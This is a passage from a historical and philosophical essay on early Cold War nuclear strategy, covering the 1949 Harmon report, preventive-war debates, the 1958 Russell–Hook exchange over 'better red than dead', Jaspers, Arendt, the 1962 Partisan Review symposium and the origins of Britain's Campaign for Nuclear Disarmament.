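| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The whole American nuclear arsenal of 1949 had little more than a quarter of the yield of one hydrogen bomb tested in the spring of 1954. Until mid-1948 only thirty to thirty-five bombers could carry atomic weapons, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of thirty-nine took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could assemble two a day, so preparing the fifty weapons in the 1948 arsenal would have taken more than three weeks. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948,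 he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Over 303 bombing runs, crews typically missed by about 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

The United States was therefore safest from atomic retaliation when its own arsenal was weakest. By 1950 it had hundreds of atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union also had a few.

### What an attack would have achieved

The Joint Chiefs had a detailed answer to this in May 1949. A committee under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet urban areas, mainly with atomic bombs, in about thirty days. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that the attack would:

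- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently;
- kill as many as 2.7 million people, nearly a tenth of the 28 million in the target cities, and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million;
- damage oil refining so badly that the Soviet army, navy and air force would gradually lose mobility.

The committee thought the bombing would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the people. It expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and to become more willing to fight. It also thought the bombing would not seriously reduce the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

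These findings were based on the assumption that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs were studying delivery separately. LeMay's exercise suggested that this assumption was optimistic. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the conclusions but considered those on morale only informed opinion.

The plan assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, and Harmon and colleagues supported using the bomb early in it. They called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, said the advantages of early use would be "transcending", and wanted every reasonable effort made to deliver more bombs. A surprise attack might have caught more Soviet aircraft on the ground, but it would still have left the problem of the Soviet army.

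The best years for an American attack were probably the early 1950s, when the American arsenal was growing fast and the Soviet one was small. Even then, Western Europeans would have suffered much of the harm, because the Soviet army could reach them even if Soviet cities were destroyed. By the end of 1954 the Soviet Union could also devastate America's allies with nuclear weapons. A victory that American leaders considered tolerable could therefore have left the allies they were trying to protect occupied or destroyed.

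### The alternatives to war

Officials had good reason to doubt that they could stop the Soviet build-up by agreement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued during Eisenhower's presidency that Soviet bad faith would make any disarmament treaty useless, citing a record of broken promises from Yalta to Korea. Eisenhower thought the Soviet Union would never accept the strict inspection that total disarmament required.

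The planners of 1954 largely agreed. They saw a mutually acceptable agreement and large-scale military action as the only ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear power, and they thought the Soviet leaders very unlikely to accept effective arms control. They still ruled out military action because they thought the United States needed only to keep the Soviet Union from using its nuclear weapons, not to stop the build-up. That required a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack. They hoped this would bring a prolonged "armed truce" and in time a peaceful settlement. Two months earlier, the council's executive secretary, Lay (1954), had circulated *Summary Statement of Existing Basic National Security Policy*, which summarized a policy of building up American strength and negotiating before both sides had plentiful nuclear weapons.

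The case for preventive war was weakest on deterrence. Its advocates could show that disarmament talks would probably fail, but they also had to show that deterrence would fail, and they had little evidence for that. The planners admitted that deterrence carried a continuing risk of accidental war, but an attack would have made war certain.

### How common the idea was

Historians disagree about how much all this mattered. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Cold War and After* (2012) that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars realized, and says that his own research changed his mind. The book's reviewers, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, praise his archival work, but two of them think he overstates this point. Robert Jervis more broadly doubts Trachtenberg's method of assembling scattered evidence into a consistent policy,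 because leaders often improvise and contradict themselves. Eisenhower's memorandum to Dulles could easily be a president thinking aloud.

Preventive war has a much smaller place in other accounts. The military historian Russell Weigley held that the United States adopted a policy of deterrence soon after August 1945. Gentile disputes this, citing the war plans. Most historians agree that Eisenhower rejected preventive war. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes more broadly that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the United States could safely dominate the escalation.

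Much of the evidence fits both views. A navy secretary, the head of the Air War College and a study group for the Joint Chiefs all proposed starting a war, so people in responsible positions took the idea seriously. But none of them could order one, and in the surviving record neither president came close to doing so.

The count also depends on the definition of preventive war. Richard Betts, another reviewer, complains that Trachtenberg pays too little attention to the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war. The same complaint applies to Gentile, who treats the Bikini board's report as a call for preventive war, although its wording also fits a strike against an attack already in preparation. NSC 68 allowed only a pre-emptive first strike, against an attack about to happen.

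## Russell against Hook, 1958

The American planners who rejected preventive war relied on deterrence but could not be sure what the West should do if it failed. In 1958 Russell debated this question with Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine of the American left. Russell held that if the only choices left were nuclear war and communist rule over the world, communist rule was the lesser evil. Hook thought Russell was wrong and that stating this view in public made both evils more likely.

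### Why Russell changed his mind

As late as 1952, Russell wrote in a pamphlet that he would resist the spread of Soviet tyranny to the West "at almost any cost". Hayhurst (1991), in *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death*, notes that the same pamphlet judged the Soviet Union worse than Nazi Germany on liberty. In his autobiography, Russell attributed his later change of view to Stalin's death in 1953 and the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954. He wrote that after these events he gradually came to blame the United States more, and Russia less, for the danger of nuclear war.

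Stalin's death mattered because Russell had blamed so much on him personally. He thought Stalin was insane, a second Ivan the Terrible, and he had long complained that Marxist historians ignored the influence of individuals. If one ruler had made the regime what it was, another could change it. The hydrogen bomb also changed Russell's view of war. In a typescript from the mid-1950s, he wrote that people had always fought as wickedly as they knew how, but that the new weapons meant neither side could now win in any substantial sense.

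Russell's views changed more slowly than his autobiography suggests. Andrew Bone, a historian at the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, traces the change in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. When Stalin died, Russell's first comment was that he feared this was not the end of Stalinism. In the autumn of 1954, months after the Bikini test, he still opposed appeasement and any slowing of rearmament, because either might encourage communist aggression and make war more likely. In a private paper at the end of 1955, he wrote that the nuclear weapons on both sides had preserved the peace. Hook made much the same claims against him in 1958.

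Russell's revisions to an essay against communism show his opinion of the Soviet Union shifting. In the first version, he wrote that the Soviet regime might become more liberal, but that this was very far from certain. When he reprinted the essay in *Portraits from Memory* (1956), he wrote that there were signs that it would. Bone concludes that Russell was influenced far more by his growing hostility to the United States than by any kinder feeling about the Soviet Union.

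Russell said that he had changed only his methods. In a passage that The Harvard Crimson quotes, he explained that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster, but that the methods available ten years earlier would no longer work. This explains why he dropped his ultimatum but not why he came to prefer Soviet rule to war, since he could have dropped it and kept supporting deterrence, as he did in 1954 and 1955.

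### The exchange

In February 1958 *Time* reported that Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to bring communist domination and preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war. Christianity Today (1958) quoted the report with disgust. Hook published "A Foreign Policy for Survival" in April, and the magazine that ran it sent Russell a copy on the 10th, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004). Russell answered with "World Communism and Nuclear War", and Hook replied with "A Free Man's Choice".

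Russell and Hook had already debated whether a democracy should keep communists out of sensitive jobs, in a 1953 BBC discussion published in *The nature of liberal civilization* (Hook and Russell, 1985). Hook quoted Lenin's instructions on illegal work and expected party members to follow them anywhere. Russell thought that Lenin had formed these views under a police state, and that communists who lived for a long time in freedom would hold them less fiercely. Russell also said that preserving liberty was worth real risks. In 1958 Hook made that argument against Russell, about a much larger risk.

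Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought Russian rule over the world so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to cease to exist. Hook was more guarded in his essay for *The Cold War and the West* (1962), a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*, where he stood by the reasons he had given in *The New Leader* and developed them further. He denied that the West had to choose between extinction and communism, and he did not say that extinction was the better of the two. He also denied that survival was worth any moral price.

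### Russell's premises

Russell's argument has four premises:

- A nuclear war may end the human species.
- Tyrannies are eventually reformed or swept away.
- Extinction is permanent.
- The only choices left are nuclear war and communist rule.

If all four are true, communist rule is the lesser evil. In 1961 Russell applied the same reasoning to the other side, arguing that a convinced Stalinist should prefer an anti-communist victory to human extinction, because later generations could improve on that outcome too.

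Hook attacked the premise about extinction, saying it was "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life and civilization, since the result would depend largely on what people did. This is a good answer to anyone who says war will end the species, but Russell said only that it might, and he himself noted that radioactive fallout tends not to cross the Equator.

Russell's argument requires only a modest chance of extinction. Suppose extinction is 1,000 times as bad as domination, and a war with survivors is ten times as bad. A war with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction is then, on average, about 109 times as bad as domination. If the chance is only 1 percent, the war is still about 20 times as bad, and extinction accounts for half of that. Hook's objection therefore lowers the figure a great deal, but on these assumptions war is still worse than domination.

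To show that tyrannies pass, Russell cited two Mongol rulers who lived about a generation apart. He thought Genghis Khan horrible and Kublai Khan admirable. He conceded that Hook could have produced plenty of contrary examples, and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument". I think he conceded too much, because he only had to show that tyrannies sometimes improve, while extinction leaves no chance of improvement.

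Hook thought it "patently absurd" to assume that war and surrender were the only options left. The balance of terror was already an alternative, and it might last until both sides accepted disarmament with controls. Russell could answer that he had spoken only of a case in which no other option remained. But then he has only ranked two outcomes, which is of little use to a government that still has other options.

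Russell did not treat surrender as his program either. The Crimson found no passage in his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that recommended it. The Spectator's reviewer (1959) admired Russell's case as one "for peace rather than for disarmament", in which the two blocs had to reach a political compromise before they could shelve their nuclear weapons. Hook was attacking a bolder policy, under which the West would disarm alone if the Soviet Union refused reasonable controls, even if communism then spread throughout the world.

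### Whether anything is worth extinction

Irving Kristol, an American co-editor of the magazine *Encounter*, put the question of values more starkly than Hook did, asking whether no world might ever be preferable to some worlds. *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in Worldview, answered that it never could be. The editors said that any sane person forced to side with either Russell or Kristol would choose Russell, though they thought nobody would probably ever have to make the final choice between life and death.

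Hook objected to a different claim, that "right" and "wrong" mean nothing unless someone will survive to use the words. By that reasoning, he wrote, passengers on a sinking ship could do anything they liked to reach the lifeboats once everyone seemed doomed. He also pointed out that some of his opponents contradicted themselves by saying both that life under any conditions was better than none and that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead.

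Hook was right that an act can be wrong even if nobody is left to condemn it, but that does not show that a war fought for freedom would be right. Russell used the example of Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death. Henry's death might have helped other Americans become free, but nobody could become free if everyone died. The Worldview editors agreed that a man may choose death for himself, but only so that others may live.

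Christianity Today treated views like Russell's as a flight from martyrdom. But a martyr accepts his own death, while a nuclear war would also kill children and people in neutral countries who had not agreed to die. Hook's example of the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto has the same weakness, because they put no neutral population at risk. They were also resisting people who meant to kill them anyway.

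### A tyranny with no outside power

The most serious objection to Russell's argument concerns the claim that tyrannies pass. Hook made it in 1962 against people who thought that the West could surrender first and resist afterwards, as many Europeans had resisted Hitler. He thought the comparison failed for several reasons:

- The resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to him. After a worldwide communist victory there would be none.
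- A communist dictatorship would set up an underground movement of its own in order to destroy the real one.
- A government that alone had nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resisters or be destroyed.

The last of these is especially awkward for supporters of surrender. A person who gave in to the first ultimatum because nobody could survive refusing it would have the same reason to give in to this one. Hook imagined such people telling the resistance fighters that true heroism meant giving themselves up to save innocent women and children.

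Past tyrannies existed in a world of many states. Some lost wars, and others faced rebels who had foreign help or a refuge abroad. None ruled the whole world with a monopoly of nuclear weapons, so their history is poor evidence of how long such a government would last. If an ordinary tyranny has a 20 percent chance of ending in each generation, it will last five generations on average. If a world government reduced that chance to 1 percent, it would last a hundred generations on average, or about 2,500 years. If it reduced the chance to zero, the result would be what later writers call *lock-in*, a political order so secure that nobody can reverse it from inside or outside.

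At 1 percent Russell still has an answer, because even a very long tyranny eventually ends, unlike extinction. At zero he can no longer appeal to future improvement and would have to argue that life under permanent communist rule was better than no life at all. That is plausible for the Soviet Union of 1958, but much less so for a world of labor camps.

Hook did not show that the chance of recovering from Soviet domination would be close to zero. He considered rescue from outside and armed resistance from below, but tyrannies can also change from the top. The change from Genghis Khan to Kublai Khan did not require a foreign army, and the signs of improvement that Russell saw after Stalin's death came from Stalin's successors. Nuclear weapons are of little use to a ruler against colleagues who want reform. Hook himself wrote that the Soviet leaders were unsure of their people's loyalty. Soviet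 rule did eventually end largely from within, although free countries still existed outside it.

Hook had another reason to doubt that surrender would bring safety. Once the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, they might be less peaceful toward the Kremlin than the West had been, and the West could end up "*both* Red and Dead". Hook needed only this prediction or the one about a nuclear monopoly to come true, though the two seem to conflict because a hostile China with nuclear weapons would be an outside power. If the communist states stayed united, nobody outside could help their subjects, and if they quarreled, nuclear war was possible again. For his argument to hold, Russell needed the communist world both to stay at peace and to remain open to change.

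### What happens when the West declares a preference

Apart from disputing Russell's argument, Hook objected to his making it in public. He argued that if the West announced that it would accept communist rule rather than fight, the Soviet leaders would have less reason to agree to controlled disarmament and more reason to issue an ultimatum. Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons, because the Soviet leaders expected to win without fighting and would start a war only if they were sure of an easy victory.

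This changes the calculation, because the probabilities now depend on what the rival expects. Let *r* be the chance of war if the West is ready to fight, and let *y* be the chance of domination if it has announced that it will yield. Leaving everything else aside, readiness has the smaller expected loss only if

*r* × W < *y* × D,

where W is again how bad war would be and D how bad domination would be. The break-even ratio is therefore *y* ÷ *r*. If *r* is 1 percent and *y* is 80 percent, readiness is the better policy unless war is more than 80 times as bad as domination.

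Russell considers a later point, when the ultimatum has arrived and the West must choose between certain war and certain domination. The break-even ratio is then one, so giving in is better if war is at all worse than domination. Someone who thinks war is 50 times as bad as domination should support readiness before the ultimatum but give in once it arrives. Hook's argument and Russell's can both be correct for that person.

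Readiness deters only if the Soviet leaders believe in it, so a person who would give in when the moment came has to hide this or find a way to commit himself in advance. Russell accepted this point when he looked back on his own ultimatum.

Hook's case also depends on *r* being very small, and *r* includes war by accident. Russell wrote that radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that American bombers had set off before anyone noticed the error. If accidents raise *r* from 1 percent to 6 percent, the break-even ratio falls from 80 to about 13. Hook's warning about China raises the ratio again. If surrender would leave a 3 percent chance of nuclear war, readiness adds only 3 percentage points to the risk, and the ratio is about 27. Even 80 is far too low for someone who thinks war is 1,000 times as bad as domination. Hook had accused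 his opponents of dogmatism about what a war would do, but he had no better evidence for his own confidence that there would be no war.

His objection also applies more to governments than to philosophers. Khrushchev had to judge what Eisenhower would do, and he could learn little about that from Russell's preferences. The objection would apply more to a movement strong enough to change Western policy.

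### If many people die but not everyone

Russell argued that tyrannies eventually pass, while extinction is permanent. This argument is much weaker if a war would leave survivors, because they could recover too. It may even favor Hook, since a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere might leave independent countries elsewhere, while a world government with a nuclear monopoly might last for thousands of years. If domination is the irreversible outcome, Russell's own reasoning about permanence is a reason to resist it. But Hook's objection applies only to rule over the whole world. If the Soviet Union controlled only Western Europe, countries outside could still shelter refugees and support resistance.

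Much of Russell's 1961 chapter is about the West's own offenses, such as its friendship with the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco. Hook thought such complaints were irrelevant when they came from people who expected nuclear war to destroy mankind, because those people would have to refuse to fight even for a perfect society. He said the same of the comfort some people took in Khrushchev being milder than Stalin. Hook was right if the war would cause extinction. If it would not, how free the West is and how harsh Soviet rule would be both help decide how large a war is worth risking.

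Hook asked why people who thought the war against Hitler was just should call it wicked to resist communism, when the Soviet camps were hardly better than the Nazi ones. Part of the answer is how many people a nuclear war would kill. Russell cited an American estimate from 1958 that a nuclear war between the two alliances would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians, and everybody in Western Europe and Britain. That is several times the death toll of the Second World War, and it includes all the Western Europeans whom a nuclear war would supposedly be fought to keep free.

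Russell also doubted that any freedom would survive among those left alive. He pointed out that even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who thought nuclear war could be justified in some circumstances, expected it to produce "disaster socialism" at best. Neither this argument nor Russell's complaint on behalf of the neutral countries depends on nuclear war causing extinction. Hook's warning about declaring a preference does not depend on it either, since announcing that the West will yield invites an ultimatum however many people a war would kill.

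## Jaspers, Arendt and the 1962 Partisan Review symposium

Russell and Hook disagreed about whether nuclear war or communist rule would be worse. Other writers at the time doubted that this was the right way to frame the choice. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers considered the two dangers equal and refused to accept one to avoid the other. In the winter of 1962, *Partisan Review* asked whether the Cold War was worth a nuclear war and published replies from fifteen writers. Several rejected the choice because the West still had other options.

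### A life worth living

Jaspers had lived under totalitarian rule. He stayed in Nazi Germany as a quiet dissenter, and by the time American troops captured Heidelberg in 1945, the Nazis had marked him and his wife for a concentration camp. In *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, Andrén (2019) traces his argument from a 1956 radio talk through a 1957 pamphlet to a long 1958 book, published in English in 1961 as *The Future of Mankind*.

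Jaspers thought that mankind would probably destroy itself in a nuclear war unless it abolished war, and that deterrence could only postpone this. He thought totalitarian rule, whether Nazi or Soviet, was an equally grave danger. Time's *Books* (1961), a review of the translation, quotes his summary: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." He used "totalitarian" to mean a system of terror that wiped out all freedom and human dignity, not dictatorship in general.

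In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) explains why Jaspers considered nuclear destruction and total rule equally grave. For Jaspers, freedom made a life human, and people showed it most clearly when they sacrificed themselves for something beyond survival. He concluded that "individual life as well as all life" could be staked for a life worth living, and that mankind must therefore not rid itself of the bomb by submitting to total rule.

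If extinction and total rule are equally bad, firmness is the better policy whenever the break-even ratio is above one. Jaspers would have disliked this reasoning, since he regarded strategists' calculations as the work of the "mere intellect", but a minister who accepted his ranking of the two outcomes would have to act on something like it.

Jaspers ranked the two dangers as equal only in their worst forms. He wrote that one atom bomb would not necessarily bring down all the others or kill every last person, and that a people blackmailed into slavery might in the end recover its freedom. He offered both thoughts as reasons not to despair, but they also weaken the case for ranking the dangers as equal. Leaving aside losses that people could recover from, nuclear war and surrender are equally bad only if the war is about as likely to kill everyone as total rule is to last forever, and Jaspers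 did not argue that.

As an alternative to war or surrender, Jaspers wanted states to limit their sovereignty through treaties and shared institutions. He doubted that politicians would manage this without a moral change in individuals, which fear of the bomb might help to bring about. According to Time, he dismissed unilateral disarmament and Gandhi's nonviolence as delusions, because the Soviet Union would have treated Gandhi as it treated the Hungarians who rebelled in 1956. He thought a world government could come only by conquest and survive only by despotism. Andrén concedes that the alternatives in the pamphlet are vague. No government can adopt a moral change in individuals as its policy, and until that change came, the world would have to keep relying on deterrence, which Jaspers expected to fail.

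### Staking other people's lives

A person may decide that he would rather die than live without freedom. Jaspers extended that decision to all life, so he faces the same objection as those who compared nuclear war to martyrdom, that the other people at risk had not agreed to it, and nor had the generations that extinction would prevent from existing. The novelist Mary McCarthy, in *The Cold War and the West*, was sure that an ordinary man with a free choice would prefer a harsh life under communism to death in a nuclear war. "Who wouldn't?" she asked. In Gallup's British poll, 21 percent did choose war, but they could not consent to it on behalf of anyone else.

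A defender of Jaspers could reply that surrender also decides for other people, since children born under total rule would not have agreed to that either. This is fair, so the lack of consent cannot settle the matter alone. But someone born under a tyranny can still choose to give up his life for freedom, as Jaspers admired, whereas someone killed in a nuclear war cannot choose to go on living. McCarthy pointed out that a living opponent of communism could still agitate, get arrested and go to Siberia, and that if the authorities shot him, his death would at least have some meaning.

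Jaspers could answer that total rule would destroy the capacity to choose, but his own example of Hungary is evidence against this. The uprising showed what Soviet troops would do to resisters, and also that many Hungarians still wanted freedom after years of communist government.

Hans Morgenthau, an American scholar of international politics who admired Jaspers, raised another difficulty. He had supported the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and had considered how the United States might fight a limited atomic war. By the 1960s he rejected any attempt to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary arms, and Bousquet thinks it likely that Jaspers's book did much to change his mind. Yet Morgenthau's essay "Death in the Nuclear Age" (1961) undermines what Jaspers wrote about sacrifice. Morgenthau argued that people who have lost their belief in an afterlife give meaning to death by dying for a cause, or by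 leaving behind descendants and works that will outlast them. A nuclear war that destroyed whole societies would also destroy these sources of meaning.

Jaspers would stake all life for the sake of a life worth living, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to live it. This formula can justify risking extinction, because the gamble may leave free people alive, though it cannot justify extinction itself. The main question is then how large a risk to run, and the formula sets no limit.

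### Arendt's two points

The editors of *Partisan Review* wrote that they feared drifting from one position to another, "always on the edge of nuclear destruction". The last of their seven questions was whether the issues in the Cold War were "so decisive as to be worth a nuclear war". In his reply, Hook restated his case against surrender. The political theorist Hannah Arendt had been Jaspers's student, and he had adopted her analysis of totalitarianism. Arendt (1962) thought that nobody could debate the question rationally while there was no rational way to use the weapons.

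Arendt objected to both slogans. People who said "better dead than red", she wrote, forgot that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species for the same purposes. Their formula went back to antiquity, when people believed that a man who lost his freedom also lost his human nature. She did not think anyone still believed this, least of all the liberals who had revived the slogan. She compared "better red than dead" to signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

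The distinction rules out appeals to heroes such as Patrick Henry. It does not show how small the risk to the species has to be, and every government that kept nuclear weapons ran some risk. It is also relevant to Jaspers, whose idea of a "truly human life" is close to the ancient belief and who applied it to all life. Arendt did not draw this conclusion. In *On Revolution*, which she dedicated to Jaspers and his wife, Arendt (1963) called his study the only discussion she knew that faced both dangers without a "mental reservation".

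Arendt's second objection concerned that phrase. She wrote that people who said "better dead than red" actually thought the losses might be smaller than predicted and civilization would survive, while those who said "better red than dead" thought slavery would not be so bad and freedom would not vanish forever. In the 1963 book she accused both sides of bad faith because each avoided the choice it had posed.

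Arendt gave no evidence of what anyone privately thought, and the best-known debaters had expressed these doubts in public. Hook called it dogmatic to predict that a war would kill everyone, while Russell's whole argument depended on tyrannies passing. Jaspers, whom she excused, had expressed both doubts. It is also not dishonest to doubt a disaster that is uncertain, but it is bad faith to treat the disaster an opponent fears as doubtful and the one you fear as certain. Someone who points out that nobody has proved a war would end the species should admit that permanent Soviet rule is also unproven.

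Some of the comfort was also poorly justified. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West*, probably the sociologist David Riesman, criticized people who assumed that recovering from a nuclear war would be little harder than Japan's recovery after 1945. Japan could draw on areas the bombing had spared and on American help, but the survivors of a general nuclear war might have neither.

### Wrong's balance of risks

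A few contributors said no. The British novelist C. P. Snow answered the last question with that one word. The poet Robert Lowell wrote in *The Cold War and the West* that no nation should possess or use the bomb, and that Americans should die rather than drop their own. *Anti-Communism* (1962), an essay in a later issue of the magazine, took such answers as a sign that intellectuals could now admit their fear of catastrophe without shame. That reading does not quite fit Lowell, who was willing to die and objected to killing. His rule forbids even retaliation, so a government that openly followed it could not practice nuclear deterrence. He did not discuss what the Soviet Union would then do.

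The sociologist Dennis H. Wrong took up this weakness in the last reply. He agreed that talk of courage and cowardice had no place here. Communities that once fought to certain death at least faced their killers, he wrote in *The Cold War and the West*, whereas a nuclear war would obliterate millions mechanically in a few seconds. But he thought the statement "nothing would justify a nuclear war" had little political meaning beyond ruling out a first strike. In practice, "better red than dead" would probably mean accepting a near-certainty of communist world domination in return for a few decades in which nuclear war was probably no longer a threat, after which the communist powers might quarrel among themselves.

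Wrong thought the risk of nuclear war could be eliminated only if a world government held a monopoly on the weapons or mankind forgot how to make them. He therefore replaced the slogan with the question of how to balance the risk of nuclear war against the risk that communism would spread. He added that giving priority to the first risk did not remove the second.

Wrong compared policies by the probabilities of their outcomes, which the slogans did not do, though he gave no figures. He thought general disarmament would be the best solution and wanted the West to keep negotiating for it, but he expected it to be hard to achieve as long as the Soviet leaders believed they could gain by frightening others more than they were frightened themselves. Meanwhile, he thought, the arms race might already have reached the point where the West could reduce the risk of war only by accepting a greater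 risk of communist expansion. He doubted that politicians could keep treating nuclear war as a possible means to their ends and still be determined to avoid it, especially when they had to stir up belligerent feeling at home to convince the enemy of their resolve.

Eisenhower had claimed that firmness over Berlin reduced both dangers. Wrong's argument suggests that this might be true of some measures for some time, then stop being true. Neither man could prove at what point that would happen.

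### When a third option is an answer

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then an adviser to Kennedy, answered the slogan in three sentences of *The Cold War and the West*. He denied that the West faced such a choice, and argued that it needed to stay armed until there was reliable general disarmament, so that its choices would not narrow. He thought unilateral disarmament was the quickest way to make the choice real. The literary critic and socialist Irving Howe (1962) rejected an anti-communist crusade, which might lead to nuclear war. He also rejected unilateral disarmament, whose supporters, he thought, barely tried to estimate how it would affect the balance of power. He admitted that the West might one day have to choose between nuclear war and surrender, but thought it pointless to decide while other courses could still help to avoid that choice.

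These are good answers to someone who claims that only two policies exist, but weaker answers to Wrong, because every policy in between carries some risk of war and some risk of Soviet expansion. The arms Schlesinger supported might deter an attack but also make an accidental war more likely, a risk he did not mention in his short reply. Howe wanted a policy that would keep Berlin from succumbing to communist encirclement "while yet avoiding nuclear war". He did not say what to do when these aims conflicted, as they did over Berlin, which the Western powers could not hold by conventional force. His other proposals were more definite. He wanted the United States to refrain from resuming nuclear tests whatever other countries did, and he was inclined to support phased disarmament by the West. A critic could ask how much each step would weaken the West militarily and how much it would reduce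 tension.

Howe's advice to postpone the extreme choice suits a writer better than a government, because a government that practices deterrence has to prepare its answer in advance. American policy, as Riesman complained, already required missiles and bombers to destroy the enemy's country after an attack had devastated the United States.

Arendt avoided the question more completely. She rewrote the editors' list as a single question about the prospects of the West, "provided nuclear war is avoided". She had reasons for optimism, since deterrence aimed to prevent war rather than win it, and she thought war might one day disappear from politics. But by assuming that there would be no nuclear war, she left out the risk that made the choice difficult.

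The contributor to *The Cold War and the West* who proposed negotiated disarmament, probably the editor Norman Podhoretz, was more candid about its risks. He wrote that even with fairly adequate inspection, a world without nuclear weapons would leave the West at a great military disadvantage, because Russia had stronger conventional forces. He would "happily" accept that risk over the dangers of deterrence. He feared that repeated setbacks in places such as Cuba, Laos and Berlin would strengthen the Americans who wanted a preventive war. If the Russians proved unwilling to limit their aims, he thought, the attempt to negotiate would at least have shown it.

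A third policy can also settle some disagreements about values without removing the rest. Suppose we add one to the invented figures for firmness and yielding:

| Policy | Chance of war | Chance of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 10% | 5% |
| Middle course | 5% | 12% |
| Yielding | 2% | 45% |

The middle course is the best of the three options for anyone who thinks war is between 1.4 and 11 times as bad as domination. That range includes people who would have disagreed when the only options were firmness and yielding, since someone who put the figure at three would have chosen firmness and someone who put it at eight would have chosen yielding. Someone who ranks the two disasters equally, as Jaspers did, should still stand firm, and someone who thinks war is a thousand times as bad should still yield.

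## The campaign for unilateral nuclear disarmament

Schlesinger and Howe both rejected unilateral disarmament, and Schlesinger thought it would lead to the choice between war and surrender. Whether he was right depends on who would disarm and how far. From 1955 to the early 1960s, people used the term "unilateral disarmament" for four different proposals.

| Proposal | What would still deter the Soviet Union | Domination it risked |
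|---|---|---|
| Britain gives up its own bomb but stays in NATO | The American arsenal, which would still protect Britain | Very little, unless the United States refused to fight for Britain |
| Britain also leaves NATO and closes the American bases | The American arsenal, but with no promise to Britain | Soviet pressure on Britain, and much more if NATO then broke up |
| The whole West gives up nuclear weapons | Conventional forces only | Soviet control of much or all of the world |
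| One side takes a small first step and invites the other to respond | Almost everything it had before | Very little for each step |

A proposal that adds only a small risk of domination may still be unwise, because it may reduce the risk of war by even less. Suppose the British bomb lowers the chance of Soviet domination by 0.2 percentage points. If it also raises the chance of war by 0.1 points, the break-even ratio is two, and anyone who thinks war is more than twice as bad as domination should favour giving up the bomb. If it raises the chance of war by only 0.01 points, the ratio is 20.

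Critics often attacked one proposal as if it were another. Worldview told its American readers that the British campaign wanted the West to disarm, although the campaign's first demand concerned British weapons. In Christianity Today, H. H. Lippincott, a retired naval chaplain, wrote that if the West stopped developing nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would automatically gain a monopoly and soon turn the United States into a satellite. But stopping development would have left the United States with the thousands of nuclear weapons it already had.

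### The British campaign

The campaign grew out of a quarrel in the Labour Party, then in opposition. In October 1957 Aneurin Bevan, the leading figure on the party's left, told its conference that giving up the bomb unilaterally would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". He had long criticized British nuclear weapons, and the speech dismayed his allies. A month later the writer J. B. Priestley argued in the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly, that Britain should give them up. His article drew a large number of letters, most of them supportive.

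Russell (1957) wrote one of the letters, *Britain and the H-bomb*. He listed three issues for British policy: whether human beings would survive, whether Soviet communism would dominate the world, and whether Britain could still rank with Russia and America. He accused Bevan and the government of deciding the matter by the third. He wrote that they were ignoring the likelihood that many states would soon have nuclear weapons and that a lunatic would govern one of them. He privately told Kingsley Martin, the magazine's editor, that Russia and America should agree to let no other country have hydrogen bombs, and that Britain could support such an agreement if it gave up its own.

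Martin held a meeting in December to discuss a national campaign. An existing group against nuclear tests agreed to merge with the new campaign in January 1958, at the home of John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, or CND, began in February. Public alarm was already high. Time reported that the government had just stated in a defense paper that Britain would answer even a major conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and that seventy Labour members of Parliament were backing a group opposed to American missiles in Britain.

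Russell's argument about the spread of nuclear weapons involved little risk of Soviet rule, since the American arsenal would remain. Its weak point was the assumption that Britain's example would influence other countries. Barraclough (1958) wrote in *Redressing the Balance* that nobody could show that British disarmament would affect any other power, so such disarmament was of secondary importance at most. Later events support him. Sweden and Switzerland considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it, although Britain kept its own. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, again without British disarmament. Fifty years after Russell's letter, nine countries had nuclear weapons, fewer than he had feared.

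### Toynbee and the archbishop

Philip Toynbee went much further than Russell had in his letter. According to Time, he wanted immediate disarmament and peace with the Russians on any terms, even surrender. *The fearful choice* (Toynbee, 1958) contains his plea and replies to it, including one from Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury.

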